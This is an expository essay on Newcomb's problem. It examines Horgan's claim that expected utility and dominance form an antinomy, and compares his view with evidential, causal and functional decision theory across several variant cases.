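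The objection has some force against the limit case, because no finite record makes a match certain. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a run of successes, 1,000 correct forecasts out of 1,000 one-boxers would support a probability of 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%, that the forecast for the next one-boxer is correct. That is more than enough for the standard case, where any probability above 0.5005 favours taking one box. But step 2 of the argument for the limit case rules out mismatches, and a chooser who is 99.9% sure of a match isn't justified in doing that, so the certainty has to come from the description of the problem.

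### An antinomy of practical reason

Horgan concludes that Newcomb's problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between principles that each have a real claim to be correct. The principles are expected utility, which he takes to favour taking one box, and dominance, which he takes to favour taking two. He holds that they "really are each partly constitutive of pragmatic rationality", so that following each is part of being rational about practical matters.

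The conflict between dominance and expected utility is rarely apparent. If each state has the same probability whichever act the agent performs, an act that does better in every state also has the higher expected utility. The two can therefore disagree only when the probability of a state varies with the act. In ordinary life it usually varies because the act influences the state, as studying influences the result of an exam, and then nobody thinks that dominance reasoning applies. In Newcomb's problem the probability varies even though the act does not influence the state.

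Dominance also differs from expected utility because it depends on which outcome is better in each state, regardless of how likely each state is. If the transparent box held one cent, dominance would still favour taking both boxes, although expected utility would favour taking only the opaque box by almost a million dollars.

Horgan distinguishes several versions of each norm, including "qualitative" and "quantitative" dominance and, for expected utility, Gibbard and Harper's counterfactual version. The antinomy depends heavily on which version of expected utility belongs to rationality. If the past is held fixed, Gibbard and Harper's formula agrees with dominance, so there is no conflict. As Dorst argued, the same formula can also agree with the evidential calculation. It is uncontroversial that rational people care about expected utility, but Horgan needs a version that favours taking one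 box to be part of rationality, which some philosophers deny. The blogger mentions Michael Huemer, who has argued that expected utility, correctly interpreted, favours taking both boxes.

This conclusion goes further than the stalemate of 1985. In a stalemate, neither side has an argument that the other must accept, but one of them may still be right. If there is an antinomy, neither side is uniquely right. Even someone who understood every argument perfectly would be subject to both norms and would violate one of them whatever they chose. That would explain why people who make no obvious mistakes have disagreed for so long, although a subtle mistake on one side could also explain it.

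Nozick, by contrast, wanted to know why one of the two arguments is defective. He took the epigraph of his original paper from Kant's discussion of antinomies, where Kant describes a natural illusion that we can make harmless but that "can never be eradicated". On Horgan's view, neither norm is an illusion. Stephen Weiss, one of Gardner's readers, came closer to Horgan's view when he suggested that the expected-utility argument maximises expectation and the dominance argument maximises correct decision. Nozick objected that this doesn't explain why the correct decision is not the one that maximises expectation. Horgan can answer that neither norm has sole authority over what counts as correct. He still needs to explain why both have some authority. Each is compelling in ordinary cases, where they agree, but that does not show that each keeps its authority where they conflict.

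According to the publisher's description of Horgan's book, the conflicting standards belong to the "ordinary concept of practical rationality". A theorist could therefore accept the diagnosis and still propose a concept without the conflict for decision theory. But this would reform the ordinary concept rather than discover what rationality had required all along.

The book's diagnosis of vagueness is similar. In the sorites paradox, removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Horgan holds that vagueness inherently involves a kind of logical incoherence, and infers that the world itself cannot be vague. In the two-envelope paradox, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever you hold, the other seems equally likely to contain double or half as much, so swapping seems to be worth 1.25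 times what you have, and the same reasoning would then favor swapping back. Horgan argues that an act can have several non-standard kinds of expected utility at once, and that these can rank the acts incompatibly. He traces this to the probabilities we assign when we lack information, which can be above zero even for things that could not possibly be so. For example, someone who does not know that the morning star is the evening star may reasonably assign some probability to their being different. In all three cases Horgan finds a real conflict where others look for a mistake in the reasoning. But the two-envelope conflict is between different ways of calculating expected utility, while in Newcomb's problem expected utility conflicts with a different kind of norm, dominance.

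### Which regret to prefer

Horgan remains a one-boxer. He writes that consistent one-boxing "wins the psychological tug of war" for him (p. 59). His reason is regret, which he considers virtually inevitable. If he takes one box, he will regret passing up $1,000 that he knew was available. If he takes both, he will very probably regret being the kind of person whom the predictor expected to take both. He strongly prefers the first regret, so he will take one box, collect his million, "and then regret that I did not take both".

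Horgan is saying what he would do, which does not settle which act is rational. The one-boxer regrets the act, while the two-boxer regrets a trait that the predictor detected before the choice. A two-boxer who finds the box empty can wish to have been a different sort of person and still think that taking both was right. The blogger thiagovscoelho calls Horgan's grounds emotional and says that a two-boxer may fairly accuse him of giving up $1,000 for no good reason.

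If regret counts as one of the payoffs, two-boxing may no longer dominate. Suppose that a one-boxer's regret is as bad as losing $100, and that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty suffers a regret as bad as losing $5,000. If the box is full, two-boxing is still better, at $1,001,000 against $999,900. If it is empty, one-boxing is better, at −$100 against −$4,000. Dominance then no longer opposes one-boxing, but this is not Newcomb's problem, which requires that two-boxing be better whatever the box contains. If the payoffs in Newcomb's problem already include everything the chooser cares about, Horgan's preference between regrets cannot be added as a further reason, and the two norms conflict as before.

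## How does Horgan's later view compare with evidential, causal and functional decision theory?

The main decision theories each give a single verdict where Horgan sees an antinomy between expected utility and dominance. Evidential decision theorists deny that dominance has any authority of its own. Causal decision theorists deny that expected utility favours one box. Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT), on which choosers should ask what output of their own decision procedure would be best, take one box and redefine dominance so that it also favours one box.

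### Evidential decision theory

An evidential theorist favours taking one box because it has the higher expected utility. On this view, dominance is only a shortcut, which works when the probability of each state is the same whichever act one performs.

Two-boxers also restrict dominance, but in a different way: they usually apply it only to states that the agent knows she cannot influence. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* illustrates the reason with a moviegoer whose windshield an extortionist will smash unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, she is $10 better off if she has not paid, so not paying dominates. But she should obviously pay, since a new windshield costs $1,000.

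Horgan and the evidential theorist both take one box, but they disagree about the $1,000 left behind. The evidential theorist thinks giving it up was part of the best act and sees nothing to regret, whereas Horgan thinks he violated a genuine norm by leaving it.

Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, challenge one-boxers to say which choice is objectively best, regardless of what the chooser knows. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a one-boxer, suggested to them that one should rank the acts by what the chooser would expect from each after learning every fact whose probability does not depend on the act. A match is such a fact, and a chooser who learned of one would expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. His proposal is close to Horgan's step of disregarding mismatches.

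Spencer and Wells reply with a case called the Frustrater. The chooser may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in B if it expected her to take A, $100 in A if it expected B, and $50 in each if it expected the envelope. Suppose the $100 is in A. Taking A then seems objectively best, but the envelope does better on Ahmed's measure, because the contents of A are not independent of the act. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that knowledge of a match settles which act is objectively best. Horgan makes a weaker claim, since he allows dominance to count against his choice.

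### Causal decision theory and Huemer's reply

According to thiagovscoelho, Michael Huemer argued against Nozick that expected utility, correctly interpreted, favours taking both boxes. The causal formula gives that result because it uses the chooser's same estimate of the boxes' contents for both acts.

If the causal way of calculating expected utility is the only correct one, there is no antinomy. Spencer and Wells show that an act cannot have the highest causal expected utility if another act does better in every state the agent cannot influence. So for a causal theorist, the dominance principle follows from the principle of maximizing expected utility, and the two cannot conflict.

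Horgan can answer that the causal calculation is only one version of expected utility, and that the evidential version is also part of rationality. Spencer and Wells agree that neither formula can settle the dispute, because each side rejects the other's formula. Huemer's reply therefore needs support from outside the causal formula. Two-boxers usually appeal to dominance for this support, but Spencer and Wells think the usual dominance argument fails.

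### Two-boxing without the dominance principle

Their counterexample to the dominance principle is the Semi-Frustrater. A chooser presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in one box and nothing in the other, and has tried to put the money in the box she will not choose. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor has scanned only half of the chooser's brain, and is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

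| | $100 in white box | $100 in black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the money is. But a right-handed press has a 10% chance of finding the $100 and is worth $15 on average, while a left-handed press is worth $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational chooser uses her left hand, even though that act is dominated.

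Spencer and Wells still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They hold that rationality requires an act if the chooser can know, even on the supposition that she performs it, that it would actually have the best result. In Newcomb's problem, she can know that she will take both boxes and that this pays more than taking one, and she still knows this after deciding. In the Semi-Frustrater, once she expects to press a particular button, she has reason to think that the other would have paid more. The principle therefore favours two boxes without forbidding every dominated choice.

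They attribute one-boxers' wealth to their surroundings. One-boxers usually choose in a room that contains more than $1,000,000, and two-boxers in a room that contains $1,000. Everyone in the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room with the same amount of money, so left-handers must do better because they choose better. Ahmed disputes the defence that two-boxers merely lacked the opportunity to get rich. He argues that people cannot use this defence if they accept the usual claim about Frankfurt cases. In these cases, a person acts for their own reasons, but a hidden controller would have forced the same act if necessary. The usual claim is that the controller deprives the person of the opportunity to do otherwise.

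The Semi-Frustrater is a problem for Horgan's claim that dominance is partly constitutive of rationality. If a fully rational person may press with her left hand, a general ban on dominated acts cannot be part of what rationality is. Horgan could adopt the narrower rule that one must choose an act that dominates *all* the alternatives. Spencer and Wells accept this rule for agents who know their own minds and every logical truth. Because Newcomb's problem offers only two acts, the narrower rule still requires taking both boxes, and the antinomy remains.

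Horgan could instead say that dominance still has normative force in the Semi-Frustrater but is outweighed by expected utility, because the dominant option is better by only $5, while the alternative is better by $35 in expectation. That reply would damage his view more. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 in evidential expected utility, while two-boxing's advantage by dominance is $1,000. If a large enough difference in expected utility can override dominance, Newcomb's problem has a correct answer, one-boxing, and is not an antinomy.

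### How functional decision theory works

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose the output of a mathematical function rather than a single physical act. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute.

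A predictor who models the chooser's reasoning has something like a second calculator. The forecast and the act both depend on the output of the chooser's decision procedure, although the act does not cause the forecast. An FDT agent facing a 99% accurate predictor reasons as follows.

1. She represents the output of her decision procedure as a variable in her picture of the world and marks everything that depends on it, including her act and the forecast.
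2. She supposes that the output is "one box" and changes the act and the forecast to fit. The opaque box is now 99% likely to be full, and the expected utility is $990,000.
3. She supposes that the output is "both boxes". The box is now 1% likely to be full, and the expected utility is $11,000.
4. She takes one box.

The numbers are the same as in the evidential calculation, but the method is closer to CDT. A causal theorist also changes one thing and keeps whatever does not depend on it, but she changes only the physical act, so she keeps the forecast as it was.

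Yudkowsky and Soares reject dominance as an independent argument for taking both boxes. They say that holding the boxes' contents fixed while changing the act is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 while the sum is still 7336. Their own dominance principle holds the dependence between act and forecast fixed, and under it one-boxing does better. They think every theory of expected utility has its own kind of dominance, so no kind of dominance is a neutral test.

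That is a challenge to Horgan, who treats dominance as a norm in its own right. He can reply that comparing the entries in each column of the full-or-empty table requires no theory. But the moviegoer could make the same comparison with her windshield. To explain why dominance counts in one case but not the other, Horgan has to say which columns matter, and the theories disagree about that.

"Newcomb's Problem Revisited" appeared two years before Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, though Yudkowsky had already presented a forerunner, timeless decision theory, in 2010. Horgan's 1981 remark about logical dependence sounds similar to FDT, but he deduced the contents of the box from the act and the certainty that the prediction matches it, however the predictor works. Suppose the predictor ignores the chooser's reasoning and consults a birthmark that, for unknown reasons, has always gone with one-boxing.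 If a match is certain, Horgan's deduction still works, but FDT recommends taking both boxes because a birthmark does not depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure.

Horgan's deduction fails if a predictor models the chooser's reasoning with 99% accuracy, because the forecast is then not certain to match the act. The dependence that matters to FDT remains, just as the answers of two good calculators depend on the same sum even though either might malfunction. FDT also gives this dependence a direction, from the decision procedure to the act and the forecast, whereas Horgan's deduction has no such direction.

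### Schwarz's criticism

In his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), based on his referee's report on the paper, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that FDT requires people to suppose the impossible. If a function outputs "one box", it is mathematically false that it outputs "both boxes", yet an FDT agent must ask what would happen if it did. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but anything follows from them. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.

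Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason about unsettled conjectures without trouble. However, someone who is unsure about a conjecture can treat both answers as possible, whereas an FDT agent who is nearly certain that she will take one box must still imagine her procedure giving the other answer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning. They say that discovering these dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

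Horgan avoids this difficulty because his later argument needs only knowledge of a match. Schwarz credits him with pointing out that a highly reliable predictor can make the backtracking reading available. But Schwarz thinks the standard reading remains available too, and is much more natural if the predictor is less reliable.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. They may face blackmail less often, but once blackmailed, they do worse than a CDT agent who pays a trivial sum to avoid ruin. He adds a case in which an agent knows that having a child would make her life miserable, but believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist. She prefers a miserable existence to none, so FDT tells her to have a child, and she ends up worse off than a CDT agent.

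Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They can argue that Schwarz's case is unfair because the agent's existence depends on what his father did. But they have no precise definition of fairness, so it is hard to tell whether such exclusions are principled.

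### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion, a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, tests whether Horgan's reasoning also applies without a predictor. A lesion makes people want to smoke and also tends to give them cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. Suppose cancer has a value of −1,000 and smoking has a value of +1. A match occurs if I smoke and get cancer, or if I abstain and do not get cancer. Suppose the probability of a match is 0.9 whether or not I smoke.

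Smoking: 0.9 × (−999) + 0.1 × 1 = −899

Abstaining: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −100

EDT favours abstaining by 799. CDT favours smoking by 1, because my choice does not affect whether I get cancer. FDT gives the same result as CDT, because the cancer does not depend on the output of my decision procedure.

I can know from statistics about smokers and abstainers that a match is 90% likely without any evidence about whether I will smoke, so my knowledge is act-independent. On Horgan's premises, expected utility then favours abstaining while dominance favours smoking, as in Newcomb's problem. This result is unwelcome because abstaining would not protect me.

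Horgan could appeal to the "tickle defence", which thiagovscoelho discusses in a version by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and I already know whether I want to, so I learn nothing more about the lesion from my choice. Suppose the urge makes cancer 90% likely whatever I do. A match is then 90% likely if I smoke but 10% likely if I abstain. Smoking is still worth −899, but abstaining is now worth −900, so expected utility and dominance both favour smoking.

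But the tickle defence may also undermine Horgan's case for one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following a version of EDT with this defence smokes and takes both boxes. To keep the conflict in Newcomb's problem, Horgan must hold that the predictor detects something the chooser cannot learn about herself before choosing.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking lesion problem badly confused and offer a case in which the tickle defence does not help. I hear a rumour that my house has termites, which would cost me $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends me a letter only if either there are no termites and I will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and I will not pay. The letter arrives. EDT recommends paying, since paying would show that there are no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, since paying cannot get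 rid of termites.

Horgan's reasoning seems to favour paying too. Without any evidence about what I will do, I know that the letter is true. If I disregard the outcomes it excludes, I either pay and lose $1,000 or refuse and lose $1,000,000. Dominance favours refusing, so his two norms conflict again. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they receive the letter. So somebody who pays the predictor cannot even say, as a one-boxer can in Newcomb's problem, that people who choose as he does usually end up richer.

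### Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes

In another variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1 million in the second only if it expected the chooser to leave the $1,000 on seeing both full. Before looking, she could know from the predictor's record that its prediction would very likely match her act, without knowing what she would do. Once she sees the million, a match means that she takes one box. If she is still 99% confident of a match, she must be 99% confident that she will take one box, so the record has become evidence about her act. Her knowledge is no longer act-independent, so Horgan's argument for disregarding mismatches no longer applies.

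His antinomy then disappears, because taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000, so expected utility and dominance both favour two boxes. Horgan's preference between regrets does not support one-boxing, because this predictor expected her to take one box.

FDT still recommends one box. The agent considers what her procedure should output on seeing a full box, and changes the forecast along with it. If the predictor is 99% accurate, and she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the values are:

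One box on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a person dying in the desert and will rescue them only if she expects them to pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, the person gains nothing by paying, but people who would not pay never get there. Schwarz thinks that a person who can already see the million should take both boxes, since they know the second box isn't empty. Both sides agree that people who take only one box tend to end up richer, but they disagree about whether that makes it rational to take only one box when the million is visible.

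Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold, because she would take one box if she could not see the million and both if she could. Horgan would also take one box only when he could not see the contents, so a chooser who followed him would have the same reason to avoid looking.

The verdicts for Horgan in the table, apart from the original problem, are inferences from his premises.

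| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT | Horgan's two norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box | Conflict; he takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain, without the tickle defence | Smoke | Smoke | Conflict, without the tickle defence |
| Termite letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Conflict |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
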